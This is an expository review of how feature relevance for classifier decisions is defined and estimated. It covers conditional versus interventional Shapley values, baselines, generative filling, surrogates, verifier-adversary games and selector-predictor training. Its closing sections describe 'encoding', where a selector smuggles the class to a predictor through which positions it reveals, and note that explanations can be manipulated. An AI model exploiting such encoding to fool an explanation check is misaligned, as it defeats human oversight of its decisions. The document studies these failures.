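# Defining which features explain a classifier's decision without modelling the data distribution

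## What does it mean for a feature to be relevant to a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input to one of a fixed number of classes. For example, it might label a scan "tumour" or "no tumour", or a loan application "grant" or "refuse". Many classifiers are neural networks with so many parameters that nobody can tell how they choose a class by reading them. Research on this problem is called explainable AI. Many of its methods produce a feature attribution, a statement of which parts of the input the decision is based on, often shown as a coloured overlay on an image.

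Most formal definitions of relevance compare an input with other inputs that share the part in question, so they depend on how the rest of the input varies given that part. Researchers rarely know this conditional data distribution for images, text or medical records. Several lines of work try to define relevance without a model of it. In one, a part of the input counts as informative if a verifier can rely on it even when an adversary chooses what the verifier sees. Logical definitions depend only on the classifier's function and what it guarantees for every input. Decision-theoretic definitions measure how useful a part is to someone who has to act.

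### Features and partial inputs

*Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) treats an input as a list of variables, each with a value from its permitted range, and a classifier as a function that assigns every such input to one of *k* classes. Unrealistic inputs are combinations of values that never or hardly ever occur in the data. The classifier assigns a class even to these, such as a loan applicant aged six with thirty years of employment. Data points are inputs that some source in the world produces, some more often than others.

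A feature is a part of an input together with its values, such as a patch of pixels with their colours, or "age 52, income 30,000". *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) represents a data point as a set of pairs, each made of a position and the value found there. A feature is a subset of those pairs, and a data point contains the feature if it includes all the pairs in that subset. One can also represent a feature by the set of data points that contain it, which allows more abstract features such as "a wheel somewhere in the picture". Much of the literature uses the word to mean a single column of a table, such as age, whereas here a single entry with its value is the smallest feature.

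A partial input contains only some entries. An ordinary classifier cannot process one, because its function needs a value in every position. Anyone who wants to know how a feature alone affects the classifier's output must therefore decide how to fill in the missing entries.

An explanation method can score every entry of the input or select a small set of entries. The map that makes the selection is usually called a *selector*, and formally it takes each data point to a feature contained in it. The size of the selected feature must be limited, because the whole input always determines the decision. In practice, the two approaches overlap. *Interactive Classification 1*, a blog post on formal interpretability, points out that most search procedures for small sets use degrees of membership, which can also serve as scores.

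### Three senses of "relevant"

In the first sense, a feature is relevant if the classifier's function uses it. Capdevielle and Cifuentes call an entry useful if changing it alone changes the class of at least one input. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, call an entry functionally irrelevant if one could write the function without it. Neither definition involves data, and nor does the definition of abductive explanations, the smallest sets of values that fix a particular decision whatever the other entries are.

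In the second sense, a feature is relevant if it predicts the class in the data, regardless of any classifier. *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes features that predict the class on their own from features that add predictive information to those already known. Neither property implies the other. Suppose the class is 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. Neither coin helps predict the class on its own, but together they determine it. If instead the class depends on one feature and a second feature is a noisy copy of it, the copy predicts the class quite well but adds nothing once the original is known.

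A classifier can use a feature that does not predict the target by itself. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a minimal example in which one feature records the target minus some disturbance and another records the disturbance. Adding the two recovers the target exactly, so the best linear model gives both the same weight, although the disturbance alone is independent of the target. Statisticians call a feature like the disturbance a suppressor variable. The medical example is a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Normal blood pressure varies with age, so a good model needs the patient's age to correct the reading.

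Conversely, a scoring method can give credit to a feature that the model doesn't use. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict death within five years from a health survey of 25,535 people. The model used age, income ratio, blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. A scoring method that follows the model gave body mass index no credit. A method that follows the correlations in the data gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with features the model uses.

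Chen and colleagues compared the two kinds of score on two tasks. In the first, they ranked each loan applicant's entries by score, replaced them with their average values one at a time from the top of the ranking, and recorded how far a model's predicted risk of default fell. It fell much faster under the ranking that follows the model. In the second, they used measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 of those measurements plus noise. The ranking that follows the data recovered more of the 40 genes. Each test measures roughly what the winning score tracks, so the results are better evidence that the two senses of relevance differ than that either is the right one.

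In the third sense, a feature is relevant if it would help someone choose between options when something is at stake. A surgeon who operates only when a tumour is at least 90 per cent likely gains nothing from a feature that raises the probability from 50 to 80 per cent, even though the feature is predictive. Raskutti and colleagues come close to this sense with risk-based relevance. They take the lowest expected loss that a given family of prediction rules can reach without the feature and subtract the lowest it can reach with it. The result depends on the loss and on the family of rules. For example, suppose one feature is a random number between −1 and 1, and a second feature and the target both equal its square. The second feature adds no information for someone who knows the first, but someone limited to linear rules predicts better with it because they cannot compute the square themselves.

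Risk-based relevance can also miss a dependence because of the choice of loss. Under squared error, the best prediction is the mean, so an entry that affects only the spread of the outcome counts as irrelevant. Raskutti and colleagues prove that risk-based relevance and added predictive information agree on which entries are irrelevant when the family of rules contains the true class probabilities and only those probabilities minimise the expected loss. Decision theory also evaluates decisions by their consequences, but it allows any rule. It defines the value of information as the gain in expected payoff that the best possible decision-maker gets from seeing a signal.

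Haufe and colleagues conclude from cases like the suppressor variable that developers of explanation methods should state the problem first and then build a method to solve it. They argue that developers tend to start from an algorithm and look for uses afterwards, so nobody has said what a correct output would be. Their recommendation seems right, but the details of the criterion matter. The minimal criterion they mention, a statistical association between feature and target, rejects both coins in the example above if it is applied to single entries, but accepts the coins as a pair.

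### Precision, entropy and information

The second sense has standard measures. Take 1,000 data points, 500 in each of two classes, and a feature that occurs in 80 data points of class A and 20 of class B. The precision of the feature is the probability that a data point containing it has the same class as the case under explanation. In the notation of Wäldchen and colleagues, for a feature $z$ and a case $y$,

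$$\Pr(z; y) = \mathbb{P}\,[\,c(x) = c(y) \mid z \subseteq x\,],$$

where $c$ gives the class and $x$ is a random data point. For a case in class A the precision is 80/100, or 0.8. For a case in class B that contains the same feature, it is 0.2.

Entropy measures uncertainty about the class in bits. If one of two classes has probability $p$, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p),$$

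which is 1 at even odds and 0 at certainty. Before anyone sees the feature the classes are even and the entropy is 1 bit. Among the data points that contain the feature it is $H(0.8)$, about 0.72 bits. The difference, 0.28 bits, is the mutual information between the feature and the class. It is the same for cases of either class, because it measures how much uncertainty the feature removes and ignores which class the feature favours. The scale is far from linear. A precision of 0.9 corresponds to 0.53 bits in evenly split data, and 0.99 to 0.92 bits.

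Wäldchen and colleagues compute mutual information conditional on the feature being present, whereas the textbook definition averages over presence and absence. In the example, 900 data points lack the feature and are split almost evenly between the classes, so the textbook figure is only about 0.03 bits. Their version makes more sense for explaining a single decision, since the data point being explained contains the feature. Oddly, it can also be negative. In data split 90 to 10 between the classes, a feature that brings the odds back to even has about −0.53 bits of information.

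Wäldchen and colleagues define relevance using the true class, while *Interactive Classification 1* uses the classifier's output. The two definitions differ where the classifier makes mistakes, and only the one based on its output describes how the classifier decides.

### The Shapley value

The best-known scoring rule comes from cooperative game theory, where the Shapley value divides a joint payoff among the players who earned it. For classifiers the players are the entries of the input. The rule needs a value function $v(S)$, which states what a set $S$ of entries achieves without the others. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, took the expected output of the model given the shown entries:

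$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\,].$$

With $n$ entries, the Shapley value of entry $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr).$$

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) describes the same quantity using a procedure that reveals the entries one at a time in random order and records how much the expected output changes when entry $i$ appears. The Shapley value of entry $i$ is the average change over all orders. The values of all entries add up to the difference between the actual output and the average output over the data.

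Two small examples show what we miss by averaging. In the first, the classifier outputs 1 when exactly one of two fair coins shows heads. In the second, the input is a fair coin followed by an exact copy of it, and the classifier outputs the first entry without using the second. In both examples, we are explaining an input for which the classifier outputs 1.

| Expected output with | no entry shown | first shown | second shown | both shown | Shapley value of each entry |
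|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Entry and unused copy | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |

The scores are identical, but a selector looking for the smallest set of features that determines the output would have to show both coins in the first case and could show either entry alone in the second.

The copy also gets credit, although the function ignores it. Sundararajan and Najmi regard this as a defect, and they found it in a linear model of diabetes progression. The model used only three of ten entries, but the other seven also received non-zero scores. This is a defect if relevance means that the function uses the feature, but not if it means that the feature helps predict the class. The conditional value function mixes the two senses, since it takes the output from the model and the weights from the data.

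### The common ingredient

Written out for discrete entries, the value function is

$$v(S) = \sum_u \mathbb{P}\,[\text{hidden entries} = u \mid \text{shown entries} = x_S]\; f(x_S, u).$$

Each way of filling the gaps contributes the classifier's output, weighted by how often the gaps are filled that way in the data. If the classifier outputs only 0 or 1 and the case is in class 1, this sum is the precision of the shown part, measured on the classifier's output. The remaining entropy is $H$ of this precision, and an entry's Shapley value is the average change in precision when that entry is added to the shown part. Similarly, for classifiers that output probabilities, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2021) note in *PredDiff* that if those probabilities are well calibrated, the value function is the probability of the class given the shown entries. They recommend taking its logarithm so that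 differences are in bits.

Precision, mutual information and the Shapley value all require the conditional data distribution. In the example with 1,000 data points, one can count the 100 that contain the feature. Counting stops working once a feature is so specific that only one data point contains it, which happens quickly for a patch of pixels. Lundberg and Lee defined their scores with the conditional distribution, but several of their approximations draw the hidden entries independently of the shown ones. According to *shapr* (2025), a paper on a software package for such scores, the results are now often called marginal Shapley values, as opposed to conditional ones. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes the conditional distribution as typically unknown, so users have to approximate it.

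## Why avoid modelling the data distribution?

An input with $n$ entries has $2^n$ subsets, and each subset has its own conditional distribution. Ten entries give 1,024 subsets and twenty give about a million. For a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, the number of subsets has 237 digits. In *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019) consider exact Shapley values infeasible to compute for more than about ten entries.

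Sampling solves part of this problem. The Shapley value is a weighted average over subsets, so a random sample of subsets gives a usable estimate. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's sampling method, works because most subsets have very little weight. But for each sampled subset, someone still has to specify how the hidden entries vary given the shown ones, which more computing power can't do.

### Why counting fails

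Counting the data points that match the shown entries quickly fails for photographs such as those in ImageNet, a large labelled collection. According to *Interactive Classification 1*, if the colours of more than about 20 pixels in an ImageNet image are fixed, probably no other image in the collection matches. Wäldchen and colleagues expect that in complex data generally, a feature large enough to indicate the class will almost certainly occur only once in the dataset. They could count matches for small features of handwritten digits only because those images are so simple.

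The measurements become meaningless when only one data point contains a feature. The measured precision is then 1 whatever the feature shows, so a patch of sky from a photograph of a ship would count as perfect evidence for "ship".

Sundararajan and Najmi showed that Shapley values can give every entry of an input the same score, whatever the function does. This happens when none of the input's values occurs anywhere else in the data. Once the procedure reveals one entry, the only matching data point is the input itself, so the expected output jumps from the overall average to the final output and the remaining entries add nothing. Each entry comes first equally often, so the scores are equal. In their diabetes data, adding a tiny amount of noise gave all ten entries identical scores. They also tried counting near matches, with values within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of the patient's,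 but the scores then depended on the width of the window, and they found no clear way to choose it.

Estimating the conditional distribution for images or detailed records requires a model that generalises from inputs that don't match the given feature values. To bound the model's error, one would have to measure how far its conditional distribution is from the true one. That requires samples from the true distribution, but the dataset contains at most one for each subset of interest. *Interactive Classification 1* concludes that the user would have to "trust one trained model to evaluate another trained model", which is a poor basis for a formal guarantee.

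### Filling the gaps independently

The simplest substitute ignores the shown entries when it fills in the hidden ones, and its crudest form draws each hidden pixel separately. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an all-black image. Keeping a cat-shaped set of pixels and filling the rest with random noise produces a black cat on a noisy background, and a classifier detects a cat. The original image contained no cat, so the outline of the selection created the feature. Under a realistic distribution, the surroundings of a large black area would probably be black too, and the cat would disappear.

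This also happens by accident. In *Interactive Classification 1*, an optimiser searched for a small set of pixels that would preserve a classifier's correct answer, "bird". It chose pixels from the bird's plain black wing that formed the shape of a bird's head looking left.

Kernel SHAP uses a milder form. It copies all the hidden entries together from a randomly chosen row of the training data, so they fit each other but may not fit the shown entries. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, a model multiplies two entries that are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability. Drawing whole rows gives an average output of 0.5, while drawing each entry separately gives 0.25.

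Even whole rows of data produce strange inputs when spliced with the case being explained. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, tested how much this matters on synthetic data with a known correct explanation. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 entries each. In 99 per cent of the points, all the entries were noisy readings of one hidden bit. In the other 1 per cent, the outliers, the first five entries were readings of the opposite bit. An outlier detector learned to separate the two groups perfectly. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the five highest scores to the first five entries. With splicing, a quarter of the explanations failed this test at the lowest noise level and two-thirds failed at the highest. With the exact conditional distributions, which Frye and colleagues knew because they had defined them, far fewer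 failed at every noise level.

The splicing itself caused the errors. A few shown entries from a point with bit 0, combined with filler from a point with bit 1, look like an outlier even when neither point is one. This is a hard test for splicing because outlier detectors are meant to detect unusual combinations, and other classifiers may be less sensitive to them. But Frye and colleagues found a related problem in real data. They trained a network to tell older from younger abalone, a kind of sea snail, using closely correlated weights and lengths. Shapley values averaged over the dataset should divide the model's accuracy among the entries. Under splicing, one measurement got a large negative share, as if the model would do better without it. When they estimated the conditional distribution instead, all the shares were positive.

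According to Wäldchen and colleagues, several research groups have shown that explanations can also be manipulated if they query the classifier on unrealistic inputs.

### Filling the gaps with a trained generator

A generative model is a network that learns to produce realistic data. Given part of an image, it can fill in what usually surrounds that part. This removes the artificial cat but leads to a different mistake.

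Suppose a classifier recognises ships by the water around them and ignores the ship. To test whether the ship itself is relevant, someone keeps the ship and hides everything else. The generator fills the hidden area with water, because every ship in its training data was on water. The classifier detects the water and outputs "ship". The ship therefore gets a high precision and a high Shapley value, although the classifier would fail on a ship in a dry dock. Wäldchen and colleagues describe the same risk for a collection in which photographs of horses carry a source tag. A generator trained on the collection may put the tag back whenever an image contains a horse, which hides the fact that the classifier relies only on the tag.

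Explanations would be most useful in these cases, but they are also most likely to go wrong here, because people usually train the generator and the classifier on the same data. Independent filling would reveal that the ship classifier is faulty, because random pixels rarely look like water.

Wäldchen and colleagues attribute the mistake to the model of the data, which makes correlations stronger than they are in the real world. But a better generator would not necessarily help. If every ship in the data is on water, the exact conditional distribution of that data also puts water around the ship. Seeing the ship then tells us about the water, so the conditional definition gives credit to the ship, just as it gives credit to an unused copy of an entry. Data with ships in other places would help, but a user who knew that such data was missing would already know what was wrong with the classifier.

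### How well can one estimate the conditional distribution?

Aas and colleagues accept Lundberg and Lee's definition and try to estimate it better. They point out that the conditional expectation is the best prediction, in squared error, of the classifier's output for someone who knows only the shown entries. They replace the assumption of independence with models of the dependence. Chen and colleagues summarise the options as drawing the hidden entries from a multivariate normal distribution, from a Gaussian copula (which combines normal dependence with the observed distribution of each entry), or from the data itself.

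Aas and colleagues report that their approximations come closer to the true Shapley values than Kernel SHAP does, for linear and non-linear models with various degrees of dependence between features. They also warn that assuming independence can produce very wrong explanations, even for a linear model. Their evidence supports modelling the dependence when the conditional Shapley value is the target. However, one can compute the true values only where the distribution is known, so users can't learn from this comparison how large the error is on real patient data.

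Frye and colleagues developed two methods for larger inputs. One is a generative model that learns to fill in the hidden entries given any set of shown ones. The other is a surrogate, a second network that sees only the shown entries and learns to predict the output of the classifier. The surrogate never models the hidden entries at all. It works because the squared error of any such prediction $g$ splits into two parts:

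$$\mathbb{E}\,|f(X)-g(X_S)|^2 = \mathbb{E}\,|f(X)-v(X_S)|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,|v(X_S)-g(X_S)|^2 ,$$

where $v(X_S)$ is the conditional expectation of the output given the shown entries. The first part is unavoidable, because the shown entries don't fully determine the output. The second part is the error of the surrogate as an estimate of the value function, and training reduces it.

Frye and colleagues measured the total error on held-out data, averaged over classes and over subsets drawn with the Shapley weights:

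| Dataset | Splicing | Generative model | Surrogate | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug use | 0.0634 | 0.0536 | 0.0441 | 0.0436 |
| Abalone | 0.0647 | 0.0293 | 0.0200 | unknown |
| Census income | 0.0344 | 0.0300 | 0.0250 | unknown |
| Handwritten digits | 0.0448 | 0.0257 | 0.0121 | unknown |

The drug data has only ten yes-or-no features, so Frye and colleagues could count matching records and compute the lowest possible error. The surrogate's error is 0.0005 above that minimum, while splicing's is 0.0198 above it, about forty times as much. The surrogate also needs about a tenth as many evaluations as the generative model for the same accuracy, but each classifier needs a newly trained surrogate, whereas one generative model can serve many.

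These figures qualify the claim that nobody can bound the error. Neither part of the sum can be negative, so the total is an upper limit on the second part, whatever the distribution. For the digits, the surrogate's mean squared distance from the true value function is at most 0.0121, apart from sampling error, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1. The limit applies to the expected output, not to the distribution of the hidden pixels, but computing the Shapley value requires only the expected output.

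The limit is an average over images, classes and random subsets, so it doesn't cover one particular patch of one particular image. A selector that searches thousands of patches for the highest score will tend to pick ones that the surrogate scores too high. We can therefore check the surrogate's scores on average, but not its score for a feature that someone chose after looking at the input.

Frye and colleagues also explained that when a classifier outputs the true class probabilities, the conditional scores measure how well each entry predicts the class and do not depend on the classifier. They checked this on the drug data, where a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicted LSD use from the use of ten other drugs. They trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 subsets of those ten drugs and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. The results agreed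 with the conditional scores of the original forest.

The evidence on images is weaker. The conditional scores for handwritten digits show the pen strokes more clearly than the spliced ones do, but that doesn't establish that the classifier uses the strokes.

The software package *shapr* grew out of the method of Aas and colleagues, and the 2026 paper on tabular foundation models uses large pretrained networks to estimate the same conditional Shapley values. Estimation is practical for tables with a moderate number of columns. The objection based on the ship still applies, because it concerns what the scores mean, not how accurate they are.

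### Intervening instead of conditioning

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reject using the conditional distribution. In their view, explaining a classifier means asking what it would output if someone set certain inputs to certain values, which is different from observing those values. Learning that a patient is 80 years old leads us to expect higher blood pressure, but typing "80" into a program's age field doesn't change the number in the blood pressure field.

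To make this precise, they separate the features of the real object from the numbers that someone feeds into the algorithm. The two are normally equal, but one can feed in other numbers. The algorithm's output depends only on what it receives, so the inputs are causes of the output, and nobody needs to know how age affects blood pressure in the world. The interventional value function is

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\,] = \sum_u \mathbb{P}\,[\text{hidden entries} = u\,]\; f(x_S, u),$$

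where $\bar S$ stands for the hidden entries. It differs from the conditional value function only in the weights, which no longer depend on the shown entries. The hidden entries keep their dependences on each other. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the value is $\mathbb{E}\,[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)]$, the expected output after an intervention.

Kernel SHAP already used this formula as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues therefore consider the approximation right and the definition it was meant to approximate wrong. They object to attempts to "improve" the software by estimating conditional expectations, citing the work of Aas and colleagues as an example.

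Intervening avoids the need to model the data distribution. To estimate $v(S)$ for any subset $S$, one inserts the shown values into many rows of the dataset and averages the classifier's outputs. For outputs between 0 and 1, the standard error is at most 0.5 divided by the square root of the number of rows, so with 10,000 independent rows it is at most 0.005. This bound is the same whether $S$ is a single pixel or half an image.

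However, the definition assumes that the classifier's behaviour on unrealistic inputs is relevant to the decision being explained. If a bank's model gives an odd answer for a six-year-old with thirty years of employment, that answer becomes part of the explanation for why a real applicant was refused. Frye and colleagues object that nobody trained the model on such inputs and that neural networks are known to behave erratically when the data changes. Janzing and colleagues can reply that the function has a value for those inputs and that they are explaining the function. The definition still depends on data, because the distribution of the hidden entries determines the average that the scores start from.

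### Comparing with a baseline

Sundararajan and Najmi drop the distribution altogether. They fill the gaps from a single comparison input $x'$, the baseline:

$$v(S) = f(x_S, x'_{\bar S}).$$

They argue that the usual justification of Shapley values proves less than it appears to. Shapley's theorem states that, for a given value function, only one division of the payoff has certain desirable properties. It is silent on which value function to use for a classifier, so several methods can each claim to be the unique correct one. For the baseline version, they prove a result about the classifier itself. Up to minor technical conditions, it is the only method with five properties:

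- Entries that the function ignores get a score of zero.
- If one adds two functions, their scores add up.
- Entries that play the same role in the function, with equal values in the input and in the baseline, get equal scores.
- Changing the units of an entry, say from Celsius to Fahrenheit, doesn't change its score.
- If the function never decreases when an entry rises, raising that entry never lowers its score.

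The theorem does not specify a baseline, and the choice of baseline can decide the result. The example of a coin and its unused copy shows how much this choice matters when both entries equal 1.

| How the gaps are filled | Score of the entry | Score of the unused copy |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional distribution | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Interventional | 0.5 | 0 |
| Baseline with both entries 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Baseline with both entries 1 | 0 | 0 |

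An entry that equals its baseline value always gets a score of zero, because revealing it changes nothing. With a black image as the baseline, no black pixel can be relevant, even if the classifier recognises a bird by its black wing. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives similar examples for tabular data. If the baseline is zero everywhere, a person's score for gender depends on which gender is coded as 0. If the baseline is the average person, someone of average height and weight gets a score of zero for both.

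Sundararajan and Najmi see the choice of baseline as useful flexibility. An applicant who was refused a loan can change some entries, such as their education, but not their age. A baseline with the applicant's own age gives age a score of zero and divides the difference in output among the entries that can change. They admit that choosing a baseline is an extra burden and that sometimes no choice is compelling. When none is, they suggest averaging over baselines drawn at random from the data, which gives the interventional value function again. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) also prefers the average output as a starting point, because a single comparison input can be arbitrary.

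Averaging also has critics, including Sundararajan and Najmi. Suppose the function adds two independent entries that are each 1 or 2, and both are 2 in the case being explained. If the first is 2 with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, their scores are $1-p$ and $1-q$. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry, because the function treats the entries alike but their scores differ when $p \neq q$. Janzing and colleagues answer that the rarer value is further from its average and so contributes more to an unusual output. Their answer seems right for a score meant to explain a departure from the average, but someone who wants to know only how the function works has no reason to care which value is rare.

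Some recent work uses "interventional" in a different sense. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) lists three ways to fill in the hidden entries: at random, conditional on the shown entries, or according to the causal structure of the data after an intervention on the shown entries. Under the third, setting a patient's age to 80 would also raise their blood pressure, but setting their blood pressure would not change their age. This requires a causal model of the world, which is usually harder to obtain than a model of the data distribution. *cc-Shapley* (2026) also holds that measuring the importance of several features together requires causal context. Janzing and colleagues designed their version to work without such context.

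### True to the model or true to the data?

Chen and colleagues proposed settling the dispute according to what the explanation is for. In their loan example, the bank's model makes the decision, so they recommend the interventional value function, which keeps the explanation "true to the model". In their gene example, the biologist wants to understand the world rather than one particular model. They recommend the conditional value function there because the explanation should be "true to the data". They consider the first purpose more common in explainable AI.

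In a linear model, an entry's interventional score is its coefficient times its distance from the average, so it doesn't depend on any other entry. The conditional score spreads credit among correlated entries, so it also depends on which entries the explanation includes. When Chen and colleagues added body mass index to the explanation of their mortality model, which doesn't use it, the scores of the other entries fell, even though the model and the patients hadn't changed.

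The two value functions agree when the entries are independent. Chen and colleagues therefore hope that researchers will find ways to rewrite models in terms of independent underlying factors, which would make it unnecessary to choose between them. Pixels and words are far from independent, and nobody has a representation in terms of such factors for most data.

They also found that one can be true to the data without conditional scores. In the gene experiment, they had first used a type of linear regression that picks one gene from a correlated group and ignores the rest. They then switched to the elastic net, a linear regression that spreads its weights over the group. Interventional scores recovered more of the relevant genes for the elastic net than for the first model. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while preparing the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. For scientific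 discovery with linear models, this is a strong practical argument against estimating conditional expectations.

The distinction is helpful, but "true to the model" can mean true to the model's formula or true to its behaviour on realistic data. For example, if a table lists height in both centimetres and inches, one model might use the first column and another the second, with the units converted. The two models give the same answer for every real person. Interventional scores credit different columns in the two models, while conditional scores are the same for both. Frye and colleagues regard a model's formula as misleading because many formulas behave identically on all realistic data. But the formula matters to an engineer who has to know what happens when the centimetre column contains a typing error.

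Ewald and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which two entries are always equal, the target is unrelated to either, and the model predicts the first entry minus the second. The prediction is therefore 0 for every real input. A common measure of importance replaces one entry with a random draw from its own distribution and records how much the squared error rises. Here the error rises from 1 to 3, so the entry appears important. The function uses the entry, but the entry doesn't affect any prediction the model will make in practice.

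"True to the data" is also ambiguous. If all ships in a dataset are on water, a conditional score correctly treats the ship and the water as equally good evidence. But a user who wants to apply the classifier in a shipyard needs to know which of the two it relies on, and the data can't show that. For a poor classifier, conditional scores mix its errors with the correlations among its inputs.

Choosing between the interventional and conditional value functions by purpose works best for tables with a few columns, where splicing inputs together distorts them less and the conditional distribution can feasibly be estimated. For a patch of an image, the interventional value function averages over pictures that look nothing like the data, and nobody can check whether the conditional value function is right for that patch.

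### Doing without the model

One alternative to modelling the data distribution is to measure the outcomes of a game. Wäldchen and colleagues train a verifier that sees only a selected feature, along with one selector that tries to help it and another that tries to mislead it. On test data, they record how often the verifier names the right class with the helpful selector and how often it avoids naming a wrong class with the misleading one. From these two rates they derive a lower bound on the average precision of the selected features, under assumptions about the skill of the misleading selector and how features are spread over the classes. They compare this with ordinary training, where a network's accuracy cannot be guaranteed beforehand but can be measured afterwards. This approach does not require a model of the hidden pixels, but the test data must still be representative.

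Logical definitions require a condition to hold for every filling instead of averaging over fillings. They therefore need no probabilities, and an abductive explanation never includes the unused copy of an entry. But they count unrealistic inputs as much as realistic ones, so a single unrealistic filling that changes the class is enough to disqualify a feature.

Finally, one can measure how much a feature improves decisions. A decision-maker, such as the surgeon deciding whether to operate, can use past cases to compare the average utility of a decision rule that uses the feature with that of the best rule that ignores it. The difference is a lower limit on the value of information, up to sampling error, because the best possible rule would do at least as well as the one tried. The calculation requires records of the feature and the outcome, and a utility for each combination of action and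 outcome, but no model of what the rest of the input might have been.

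## Can a classifier be trained to decide from selected features alone?

Hidden entries need filling in only because an ordinary classifier expects a value in every position. The simplest solution is to train a classifier on partial inputs, with a placeholder for each hidden entry. Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016) and Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) built classifiers of this kind. Wäldchen and colleagues describe the design as a selector that receives the whole input and chooses a feature, and a predictor that predicts the class from that feature alone.

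The predictor can't use anything it doesn't receive. If it recognises ships from patches that contain no water, it doesn't rely on water, and we can establish this without imagining the ships in other surroundings. High test accuracy shows that the predictor received good evidence, but it doesn't guarantee that the selected features are informative, because the selector has seen the whole input and can pass on evidence that the features don't contain.

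### The variational bound

Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, used a selector and a predictor to explain an existing classifier. Let $Y$ be a class drawn from the classifier's output probabilities for an input $X$. The selector chooses a set $S$ of $k$ positions, and $X_S$ stands for the values found there. The aim is to make the mutual information between $X_S$ and $Y$ as large as possible. By definition,

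$$I(X_S;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{P(Y\mid X_S)}{P(Y)}\right] = H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\,[\log_2 P(Y\mid X_S)],$$

where $H(Y)$ is the entropy of the class before anyone sees a feature. The selector has no influence on $H(Y)$, so only the last term matters. It contains $P(Y\mid X_S)$, the classifier's average output over all ways of filling the gaps, which requires the conditional data distribution.

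Chen, Song and colleagues replace this unknown quantity with the output $Q(Y\mid X_S)$ of a predictor. For any given shown values $x_S$, the predictor falls short of the true probabilities by

$$\sum_y P(y\mid x_S)\,\log_2\frac{P(y\mid x_S)}{Q(y\mid x_S)} \;\ge\; 0 .$$

This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only if the two distributions are equal. Averaging over the shown values gives the variational bound

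$$I(X_S;Y) \;\ge\; H(Y) + \mathbb{E}\,[\log_2 Q(Y\mid X_S)] .$$

Training raises the right-hand side by adjusting both networks. It needs only inputs, the classifier's outputs and the selector's choices.

In principle, every set of $k$ positions needs its own predictor, but Chen, Song and colleagues use one network for all of them, with the hidden entries set to zero. Showing or hiding an entry is an all-or-nothing choice, which gives the training algorithm no gradient, so during training they multiply the entries by random weights that are close to 0 or 1 but vary smoothly with the selector's scores. After training, explaining an input takes a single pass through the selector, whereas Kernel SHAP needs thousands of evaluations of the classifier.

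The derivation leaves the meaning of $X_S$ ambiguous. It can mean the values at certain positions, or those values together with the fact that the selector chose these positions. The predictor always receives both, because the placeholders in its input show which positions were chosen. The bound therefore limits the information in the whole message, values and choice of positions together, which can be much larger than the information in the values alone.

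### Sea for boats, sky for islands

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the difference with photographs of boats and islands. Suppose there are 500 of each, and every photograph contains the same sea and sky. The selector shows the sea if the photograph contains a boat and the sky if it contains an island. The predictor soon learns this code and is right every time.

| | The selector shows the sea | The photograph contains the sea |
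|---|---|---|
| Number of photographs | 500 | 1,000 |
| Probability of a boat | 1 | 0.5 |
| Information about the class | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The middle column describes the message, and the right-hand column describes the feature. The feature has a precision of 0.5, the same as guessing. The right-hand side of the variational bound is 1 bit, which is correct for the message but wrong for the sea.

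*Interactive Classification 2*, a blog post on the same protocol, points out that the selector can classify the input itself and send the result in an arbitrary code. The feature it shows may then be unrelated to the features it used. The predictor's accuracy then measures only how well the selector classifies, and nobody can see how the selector works. An adversary could exploit the code by showing the sky in a photograph of a boat. Yu and colleagues (2019) add a second classifier to discourage such codes.

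High predictive accuracy also doesn't show that an explanation reveals anything specific to the model being explained. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds predictors solely from the curves that explanation methods produce. One of these predictors scored 0.895, against an average of 0.917 for the four models being explained. But an additive model fitted directly to the data, without any explanation, scored 0.900.

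### How little a selector needs to show

In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) use the term encoding for cases where the choice of features transmits the class. They proved that training the selector and classifier jointly rewards encoding. Suppose the input determines the class, there are no more classes than input entries, and training penalises every additional entry shown. Then the best possible selector shows at most one entry per input. It assigns a different position to each class and shows whatever value is there. In a 784-pixel image, the position of one pixel can carry 9.6 bits, while identifying one of ten digits requires only 3.3.

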